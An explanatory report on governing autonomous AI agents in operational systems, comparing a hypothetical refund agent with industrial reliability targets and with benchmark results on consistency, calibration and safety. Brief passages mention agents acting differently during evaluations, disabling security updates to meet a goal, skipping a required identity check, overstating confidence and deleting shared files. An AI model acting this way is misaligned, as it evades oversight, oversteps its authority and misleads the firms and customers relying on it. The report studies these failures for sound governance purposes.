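# Why firms struggle to govern autonomous AI agents in operational systems at industrial reliability standards

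## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools, such as database queries, payment instructions or server commands. Companies already use language models to draft emails, summarise documents and suggest code. They find it much harder to let an agent act on its own inside an operational system, meaning a live system whose state directly affects customers, money, services or equipment. Examples include payment ledgers, cloud platforms, customer accounts and plant controls. An agent that makes a bad entry in a payment ledger moves money, whereas a bad paragraph in a draft takes only a minute to edit.

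*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent, and leading developers define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's definition is more useful to a firm because it makes clear that the firm gives up control over which steps happen and in what order.

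Lack of ability is not the main obstacle. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists updating customer records, filling in online forms and installing and testing software among the model's abilities. In December 2026 OpenAI made its "dots", personal agents that take on continuing responsibilities, available to more subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can notice that a television has become cheaper since its owner bought it, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the owner approves. Agents still fall short of skilled staff on some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

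### The agent loop

Underneath, an agent is a fairly simple program. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the environment and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model works out what to do next and returns either a final message or a request to call a tool.
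3. If the model has requested a tool call, the program runs it.
4. The program adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

The model only produces text. Its information about the current state of the world comes from tool results, and it can change the world only when the surrounding program runs a tool call. One request can involve hundreds of calls. When the accumulated text nears the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a summary, and any summary can omit a detail that matters later.

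Bolin also points out that the closing message is only part of an agent's output. In Codex, the main output is often the code the agent has changed on the user's machine. The message reports those changes, so someone who reads only the message has not checked the work.

A hypothetical refund agent at an online retailer handles 2,000 cases a day and takes 10 actions per case, for a total of 20,000 actions a day. The job is realistic. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives issuing refunds as an example of what a customer-support agent can do, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists incorrect charges and refunds as the most common violation in its tests.

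A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent opens the message, looks up the account, checks the customer's identity, finds the order, finds the payment, reads the carrier's delivery record and reads the refund policy. Those seven actions only read data. The agent then pays the refund, updates the order record and writes to the customer. At that ratio, about 6,000 of the day's 20,000 actions change something, and up to 2,000 of those pay out money.

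Now suppose the account holds two orders for the same kettle, one of them a gift bought by someone else, and the agent picks the wrong one. The payment lookup and the delivery record then return accurate data about the wrong order. The agent refunds the wrong card, marks the wrong order as settled, and sends the customer a polite, well-written confirmation. Every step after the fourth follows sensibly from the one before. Anthropic lists this potential for compounding errors among the drawbacks of autonomous agents.

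### How agents differ from older automation

Companies have long let ordinary software move money unsupervised. A refund program might return the purchase price to the original card if the warehouse scanned the returned item within 30 days of delivery. If such a program checks five yes-or-no conditions, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A tester can check them all, and the program will handle each one the same way next year.

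Nobody can do this for the refund agent, because its input is whatever customers choose to write. Even prompts that appear identical can lead to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts in 2026. The guidance attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the environment.

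A wrong fixed rule does damage across many cases, but it produces the same mistake every time, so an engineer who finds the mistake once can fix it for every later case. An agent's mistake may not recur when the engineer runs the case again.

Workflows are a middle option, in which a model does particular jobs at fixed points in a path set by programmers. In a refund workflow, the model might classify the complaint while ordinary code decides whether to pay. Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents, and recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters and agents for problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. *Building an internal agent*, by an engineer at Imprint, describes a project that began with the conviction that a model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity. The engineer still thinks that is possible but now doubts that it is a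 good solution, because ordinary software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly. Imprint ended up supporting both approaches.

An AI agent is worth using for the cases that rules do not cover, but nobody could list and test those cases beforehand.

### The same error rate in two kinds of use

In assistive use, a person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect, and autonomous use removes that review. Each covers part of a longer scale of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry has its own levels for self-driving.

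*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The roles range from an operator, who directs everything, to an observer, who mostly watches. An agent asks an approver only when it reaches an action that the firm has marked as risky, so the same agent can be both assistive and autonomous. If the refund agent must ask a clerk before paying more than $500, the firm is using it assistively for large refunds and autonomously for the rest.

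Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A firm can make a capable model consult someone before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job.

What the choice does to a given error rate is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the refund agent gets 90% of cases right. In assistive use it proposes a decision and a clerk checks it. Assume (these timings are invented too) that a clerk needs ten minutes to settle a case from scratch and three minutes to check a proposal, and that the clerk catches every mistake and redoes the case. The average case then takes 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 minutes instead of 10, and the day's 2,000 cases take about 133 hours of work instead of 333. In general, the assistant saves time as long as

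checking time < (1 − error rate) × time to do the case by hand.

With these timings, the break-even error rate is 70%, so an assistant that was wrong more than half the time could still be worth having.

Without the clerk, the same agent puts 200 wrong decisions into effect every day. A clerk who catches only nine mistakes in ten would have let 20 through, so the benefit of review depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. A firm also has a clear reason to drop the review, because checking takes 100 of the 133 hours that remain.

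Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". They attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to human review.

The 200 bad decisions would be easier to manage if they were predictable. If all of them concerned orders paid for with gift cards, the firm could send those orders to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks to one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task.

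The error rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. The same paper describes two hypothetical file-management agents that both get 80% of tasks right. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. This difference matters less in assistive use, where a reviewer can reject either action before it happens, but in autonomous use it may decide whether the firm can run the agent at all. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, ties the risk of agent failures to the stakes of each action and to its reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo the effects and at what cost. The retailer can probably recover a $60 overpayment, but it cannot recall an email that has given one customer another customer's address.

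### What the firm has to solve

Delegated discretion is the set of choices a firm leaves to an agent within the authority it has granted. Firms already delegate discretion to employees, but sources differ on how far the same methods of governance suit agents. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, which summarises a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, recommends managing agents more like human coworkers than like traditional tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that governance mechanisms for people do not always carry over to agents.

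The doubts look well founded for the refund agent. Doing its work by hand would take about 42 clerks on eight-hour shifts. A clerk who misreads the policy affects only their own cases, and a colleague may well notice, whereas the same mistake by the agent can affect every case of that kind from the first morning.

At this volume, it is hard to prove that the agent is reliable enough. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function, without unacceptable side effects, for a stated period under stated conditions. A trial of 500 cases covers only a quarter of one day's work. An agent that gets one case in 1,000 wrong would make about two mistakes a day in service, but would have a 61% chance of finishing that trial without an error (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). An agent that handles a case correctly once may also fail on the same case later. Rabanser and colleagues give the example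 of an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. According to the Australian guidance, agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation, so even a long trial could mislead.

When an AI agent acts, the firm has to specify what it may decide. A policy such as "refund damaged goods" doesn't settle what to do when the photograph is blurred, the claim comes on day 31 because the carrier lost two days, or the customer is reporting a third broken kettle this year. Each choice is small, but the agent makes thousands of them. It will fill the gaps in its instructions, perhaps not as the firm would have wished. In an example from the Australian guidance, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a reboot.

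Explicit rules help less than one would hope. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that is told always to verify identity but skips the check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is genuine, so no harm results, but an impostor who guessed a reference could get through the same way. A sentence in the prompt that forbids refunds above $500 is only an input to the model and does not stop the payment tool from accepting a larger amount. Codex has a similar gap. Bolin explains that its sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

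The volume of an agent's actions makes it hard to supervise. Twenty thousand actions a day is one every 4.3 seconds, around the clock. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are often so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. The retailer could instead check one case in 20, which means 100 cases and a manageable five hours of work a day. But if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer will see only about 10 of the day's 200 bad decisions, and if the review happens afterwards, those 10 will already have taken effect. Checking every case beforehand would take the full 100 hours. The MIT Sloan article describes the same trade-off, in which too much supervision cancels the benefit of autonomy and too little exposes the firm to operational, compliance and reputational risks.

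The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A single $60 refund seems to qualify, but it is less clear that 2,000 refunds a day, totaling up to $120,000, do.

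## What do industrial reliability standards demand, and how do they apply to agents?

Whether 2,000 refunds a day count as low-risk depends on how often the agent gets one wrong and how much harm follows. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and cloud services answer the same kind of question with numerical targets. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, began attaching probabilities to failures of aircraft systems in 1982, according to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

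Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the stated inputs, tools, users and conditions for which the claim holds) and evidence from inside that envelope. A statement like "our agent is 99% reliable" is too vague to check because it includes none of these.

Defining failure takes some thought even for refunds. The retailer will count a payment of the wrong amount or to the wrong person as a failure. Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable ways of reaching a right result, such as unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy or policy. On that definition, an agent that skips the identity check has failed even if it pays the right customer. An agent that passes a case to a clerk because the evidence is incomplete has succeeded, but this rule needs a limit, because an agent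 that passed every case to a clerk would never fail and would process no refunds.

A usable reliability claim might read, "For English-language damage claims on orders under $500, with the current model, prompt and tools, the agent breaks a payment or privacy rule in fewer than one case in 1,000 and passes at most 15% of cases to staff." A message in French about a $4,000 order falls outside these conditions, so a good record on cases that meet them is no evidence of how the agent will handle it.

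### Targets in plants, aircraft and cloud services

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions, such as a pressure sensor that triggers a relief valve, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two targets, and the one that applies depends on how often the function has to act. A low-demand function has to act at most once a year, and Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the home smoke alarm as an example. Engineers rate these functions by the probability of dangerous failure per demand. They rate functions that act more often, or run continuously, by dangerous failures per hour. The table combines Intertek's figures with the risk reduction factors in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), which show how many times less frequent an accident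 becomes when a low-demand function guards against it.

| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | Risk reduction (low demand) | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

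The refund agent handles about 83 cases an hour, so its reliability should be judged on the hourly scale. Even SIL 1 on that scale allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running, during which the agent would handle 8.3 million cases. An agent that gets 95% of cases right would make about 100 mistakes on its first day. It is easy to use the per-demand scale by mistake, and on that scale the same agent looks like SIL 1 because it fails once in 20 cases.

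The comparison shows only the difference in scale, because a wrong refund rarely injures anyone and IEC 61508 doesn't apply to it. But Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) won't accept a claim that a control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours unless its owner treats the system as safety-related.

In aviation, the more severe a failure is, the rarer it must be. Under FAA guidance, a failure that causes passengers physical distress, possibly with injuries, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that seriously injures or kills a few people may occur at most about once in 10 million hours, and a catastrophic one, which usually means the loss of the aircraft, about once in a billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take 274 years to fly a billion hours.

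Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to show that no such failure is catastrophic. The refund agent has no comparable protection. In the case of the two kettles, one wrong choice was enough to send money to the wrong card. A retailer that applied the FAA's rule to its most serious outcomes, such as disclosing one customer's address to another, would make sure they could happen only if two separate safeguards failed.

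The FAA guidance also covers systems too complex to test exhaustively. Their developers write down all the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This is probably the closest precedent for agents, but it is hard to apply to them. Developers don't build a language model from a list of requirements, so an engineer can't trace an agent's refund decision back to the requirement that should have produced it.

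Cloud companies accept far more failures. Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes service level objectives, which are targets for the reliability that customers experience. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. A service with a 99.9% target and 3 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 failed requests. Measured in time, a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, the monthly figure that a Google speaker gives in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that downtime is usually uninformative for Google's own services, because a service spread around the world is nearly always working somewhere.

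Google considers 100% reliability the wrong target. Each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, costs more and matters less to customers, whose own connections also fail. Changes are the leading cause of outages, so a service that must never fail could not be changed.

With a 99.9% target, the refund agent could get 60 of its 60,000 cases wrong in a 30-day month. An agent that gets 90% right would use up that error budget in a little over seven hours. The budget counts every failure equally. That works for web pages, because a user can reload a page that fails, but some of the refund agent's errors do far more harm than others. The retailer would do better with a separate budget for each level of severity, much as the FAA sets separate limits.

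### Finding and correcting failures

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify where failures could come from, which a reliability target doesn't specify. They go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what might cause the failure, what effects it would have, how people would detect it, and what could prevent or limit it.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by sorting failures into four levels. The first covers technical components, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction or a data source that is out of date. The second covers the operational loop, where the agent may pick the wrong tool, skip a check or keep retrying. The third covers conduct, such as exceeding the agent's authority or breaching privacy. The fourth covers groups of agents that amplify each other's errors, and weak governance around them.

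One row of their analysis covers unsafe actions and fits the two kettles well. The effects entry and the retailer details below are additions to that row.

| Entry | General form | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Unsafe action | Refunds the wrong one of two matching orders |
| Effects | Depend on the system | Money goes to the gift buyer's card, the customer gets nothing and the order record is wrong |
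| Causes | Ambiguous procedure, excess permissions, mistaken target, no rollback | Instructions ignore duplicate orders, and the payment tool accepts any order on the account |
| Warning signs | Action outside the task's scope, access to credentials, attempt at a destructive action | Two orders contain the same product, and the card belongs to someone other than the writer |
| Controls | Minimal permissions, independent action gate, confirmation, rollback | Customer confirms the order, separate software blocks a mismatched card, and payment waits 24 hours |

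None of the controls in the last row requires a better model. The action gate, for example, is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against fixed rules and can block it.

A firm also has to decide which rows to work on first. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. In an invented example, the agent sends 20 refunds of $60 to the wrong card every day and leaks a customer's data once every 100 days, at a cost of $200,000. The wrong refunds cost $1,200 a day and the leaks an average of $2,000, although the leaks are 2,000 times rarer. Pan and colleagues write that agents commonly have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A firm that looked only at its first month of refunds might well find no leak and conclude that wrong cards were its main problem.

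FMEA covers only the failures that someone thinks of in advance. Teams learn about the rest when they happen, through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff record each failure, its severity and the version of the system that produced it. The team then finds the cause, makes a change, and compares the failure rate before and after. In the kettle case, the customer complains, staff find the second order in the log, and the retailer instructs the agent to ask which order the customer means. The retailer then counts wrong-order refunds per 10,000 cases over the following weeks.

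Customers who lose money will report it, but the gift buyer who receives an unexpected $60 has much less reason to. The retailer therefore needs to sample cases itself, or the loop will correct underpayments but not overpayments.

### What has to be reinterpreted for agents

Pan and colleagues think that reliability engineers can start work on AI using established statistical methods, though some of the basic terms in those methods need new meanings.

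An agent can also fail in how it reaches its result. Pan and colleagues even count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. This standard is sensible in principle, since an agent that is right by luck will eventually be wrong. It is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model can give a fluent explanation afterward that had little to do with its decision. The retailer can more easily check the order of actions, such as whether the agent looked up the customer's identity before it paid.

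Exposure is the amount of use over which a firm counts failures. Firms usually measure it in miles for a car, and could measure it in hours of work, cases or tool calls for an agent. The failure rate depends on the unit. If an agent handles 2,000 cases a day and makes 20,000 tool calls, twenty wrong refunds are 1% of its cases but 0.1% of its tool calls, so a supplier could quote either figure for the same performance.

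Pan and colleagues show how event counts can mislead without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. They use records of self-driving car tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove so much further that its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593. Published collections of AI agent incidents describe what went wrong but not how much the agents were used, so a firm can use them to help fill in its FMEA but not to estimate how often each failure will occur.

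Of the terms in reliability standards, "repair" changes meaning the most when applied to agents. A technician who replaces a worn seal in a pump returns the pump to a known condition, so the earlier test results still describe it. Firms can repair an agent by retraining it, giving it a new policy or tightening its action gate, but they have to check the failure rate to see whether the repair worked. In the California data, disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, while Waymo's apparent improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

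A repair can also cause new failures. An instruction to ask about duplicate orders becomes part of the prompt in all 2,000 daily cases, and the agent may start to question customers who have only one order. The earlier tests provide little evidence about this because the firm ran them on an agent without that instruction. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that evidence expires when the model, prompt, policy or tools change, and that the firm must document the change and retest whatever it affects, a process called requalification.

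It is hard to tell what a change to an agent will affect. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions use an altered line of code, but there is no equivalent way to trace the effects of a sentence in a prompt, let alone a new version of the model. The cautious response is to retest everything after each change, but that makes frequent improvement expensive. A retailer that edits the prompt every Monday never has more than a week of evidence, or 14,000 cases, about the agent it is running. If the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, that evidence no longer applies to the running agent, and the retailer doesn't know.

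The corrective action loop requires frequent changes, but each change weakens the evidence that the agent is reliable. Tightening an action gate is probably the least disruptive repair, because it leaves the model and prompt unchanged. The firm should still check what the agent does after the gate blocks an action.

### The objection that people make mistakes too

A manager might reasonably object that clerks also get refunds wrong, and that nobody expects them to make only one error in 8 million cases. Published error rates for people are high. Even in a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that an operator who must respond to a dangerous condition will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. If exceptional care has gone into the alarms, instructions and training, it accepts a failure rate as low as one in 100, but no lower.

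These figures cover responses to demands such as alarms in an industrial plant. A clerk processing a routine refund probably makes mistakes much less often, but the retailer would have to measure its own staff to find out how often. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. Instead, it asks whether the crew will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. If not, it requires a change to the task or the system.

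Industry nevertheless meets very strict targets despite such operators, because it doesn't depend on any one person or device. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, works through an example from an oil and gas project. Gas can build up in a vessel and cause an explosion, and the project's target is at most one such event in a million years. Plant staff estimated that pressure would reach the danger point about 22 times a year. An automatic safety function then opens a valve. If it fails, a bursting disc and a second relief device can still release the pressure. King multiplies the failure rate of the safety function by the probabilities of what must go wrong afterwards:

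0.05 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.000001 per year.

The safety function may therefore fail once in 20 years, which is only SIL 1, and the plant still meets its target.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The 61508 Association calculates that a safety function with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves makes the accident 777 times rarer. That figure drops to 295 after allowing for more faults that disable several parts at once and for annual tests that miss some hidden faults. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, if necessary through different technology, manufacturers or software.

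Independence is harder to achieve with agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If one agent misses one wrong refund in 100 and a second agent checks its work, the retailer can't assume that only one in 10,000 will get through, because both agents may misread a policy in the same way.

The objection is therefore right that a firm doesn't need a faultless agent. If an agent makes fewer and no worse mistakes than a clerk, and the same checks stay in place, replacing the clerk is an improvement. But the checks often change too. A clerk's supervisor approves large payments, and a colleague notices an odd case. If the agent replaces all three people, the retailer goes from three layers of protection against errors to one.

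### Language models in plant control

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were among their co-authors. The guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard way of arranging a plant's systems into levels:

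| Level | What it contains | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse plant data |

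The agencies place language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This placement describes typical practice and doesn't forbid using them at lower levels. The agencies are firmer about safety, advising that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information, which could lead an operator to run equipment in an unsafe condition.

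Models have improved a lot in the year since, so the concern about reliability may have weakened, but other parts of the advice depend less on model quality. The agencies want firms to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They prefer the plant to send data out to the AI system, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the plant. They also want any process that uses AI to have conventional automation or manual control to fall back on, and they warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to take over.

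The refund agent belongs at the business levels, where the agencies expect to find language models, but the advice about falling back is useful there too. If the retailer has to switch the agent off one morning, 2,000 cases will still arrive that day. The old fixed-rule program could settle the simplest ones, but the rest would need clerks who still remember how to do the job.

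## How reliable are current agents when tested?

Tests of AI agents don't yet produce the kind of failure rates that plant and aircraft engineers use. Rabanser and colleagues explain that agents in general still lack an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stable operating conditions. As a first step, they score agents on twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They chose these groups because the same concerns recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. A firm can use the scores to compare agents, but not to show that any agent meets a target such as SIL 1.

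### How the tests worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The 165 questions they used from GAIA require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and pays refunds. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

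Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They also injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls, renamed data fields, and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record of the run for broken rules.

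The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's dashboard. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Same kinds of action on each run | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Same sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
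| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Success rate kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Success rate kept when the wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
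| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

### Consistency

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its outcome is the same each time, so the consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which succeeds 80% of the time.

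*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores of 30% to 75% for 14 models. These scores came from an earlier version of the formula, which gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so they were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives partial credit, so the higher scores now on the dashboard are not evidence of progress.

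An agent is much more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts than to succeed every time. With a 90% chance of success on each run, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five independent attempts, but it will succeed in all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The higher figure is relevant to a programmer who can try several answers and keep one that works. The retailer doesn't have that option, because its agent pays out the money on the first attempt. If five customers report a cracked kettle in the same words, there is a 41% chance that the agent handles at least one of the reports incorrectly.

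Across runs, agents repeated the same kinds of action more consistently than they repeated their order. Suppose that on one run the refund agent checks identity, finds the order, pays and writes to the customer, and on the next it finds the order, pays, checks identity and writes. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix of actions scores 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 0.5. The database may look the same after both runs, even though the second run issued the refund before checking the customer's identity.

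Based on the resource scores, an agent's costs also typically vary between runs by roughly 20% to 40% of the average, which makes budgeting harder. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more.

### Robustness

Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks as written and 68% when they are reworded scores 68/80 = 0.85.

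Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but the fault test is milder than it sounds. Although a fault hits one call in five, according to the published procedure the testing software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and finally 70% chance of recovery. As a result, only about 2% of calls fail permanently (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02). Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cover a narrow range of the disruptions agents face in deployment.

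Rewording requests caused more trouble, which matters for an agent that has to handle whatever customers write. The effect depended on the kind of task. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, probably because a reworded request still leads to the same few valid actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search. The τ-bench result is fairly encouraging for the retailer, whose agent has a short list of tools.

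### Predictability

A firm that can't review every case wants the agent to refer the doubtful ones to a person. Calibration and discrimination measure whether the agent's stated confidence is good enough to identify those cases.

To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap. An agent that reports 95% confidence every time and succeeds 75% of the time scores 0.80. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so an agent whose ratings are unrelated to its success scores 0.5.

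Suppose the refund agent gets 1,800 of the day's 2,000 cases right and reports 90% confidence in every one. Its calibration is perfect, so the retailer can expect 200 mistakes, but it can't tell which cases are wrong. Now suppose the agent reports 99% confidence in every case it gets right and 97% in every case it gets wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, but a manager who takes the numbers at face value and reviews only cases below 95% will review none. The retailer needs discrimination to decide which cases to send to clerks, and calibration to decide how many. It can correct for poor calibration by checking past cases and moving the cut-off, but this won't help if the ratings don't separate good decisions from bad ones.

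Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has improved less consistently. On GAIA it has not improved much, and it fell for some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues write that it has generally improved on τ-bench, but their more detailed results only partly support this. For most models, excluding the low-confidence τ-bench tasks raised accuracy no more than excluding tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

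If clerks reviewed the 400 cases with the refund agent's lowest confidence ratings, they would see about 100 of the 200 mistakes at the dashboard's best discrimination score, 0.75, but only about 48 at its worst, 0.54. They would see about 40 if they picked 400 cases at random. These estimates assume that the ratings follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong cases.

The researchers asked for a rating after the agent had finished the task, but a retailer would need one before the payment, when the agent has less information about how the case will turn out.

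### Safety

Recent models break rules much less often. The dashboard's best compliance score is 0.99 and its worst is 0.67. With a score of 0.98, the refund agent would still break a rule in 40 cases a day, though most violations in the tests were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong amount, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so an agent with one serious violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four minor ones. Few firms would consider the two equally safe if the serious violation were a leak of customer data. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters,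 but averaging within the safety score can hide them too.

### Is reliability just another name for capability?

Agents that sometimes fail can have the same success rate but differ in how predictable their failures are. Rabanser and colleagues accept that waiting for more capable models would be enough if those models became perfectly accurate, since an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim full confidence every time. But they point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy.

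The dashboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. Across its 15 agents, the correlation between success rate and overall reliability is about 0.92. Much of that correlation comes from how the researchers built the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability and uses the Brier score for predictability. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 20% to 80%, its Brier score rises from 0.35 to 0.83, even though it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the dashboard's top and bottom agents.

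The separate scores fit the researchers' view better. Outcome consistency correlates with success rate at only about 0.43, and the most accurate agent on the dashboard is tied for the lowest discrimination score. A firm choosing an agent should probably ignore the overall score and look at the metrics that matter for its task.

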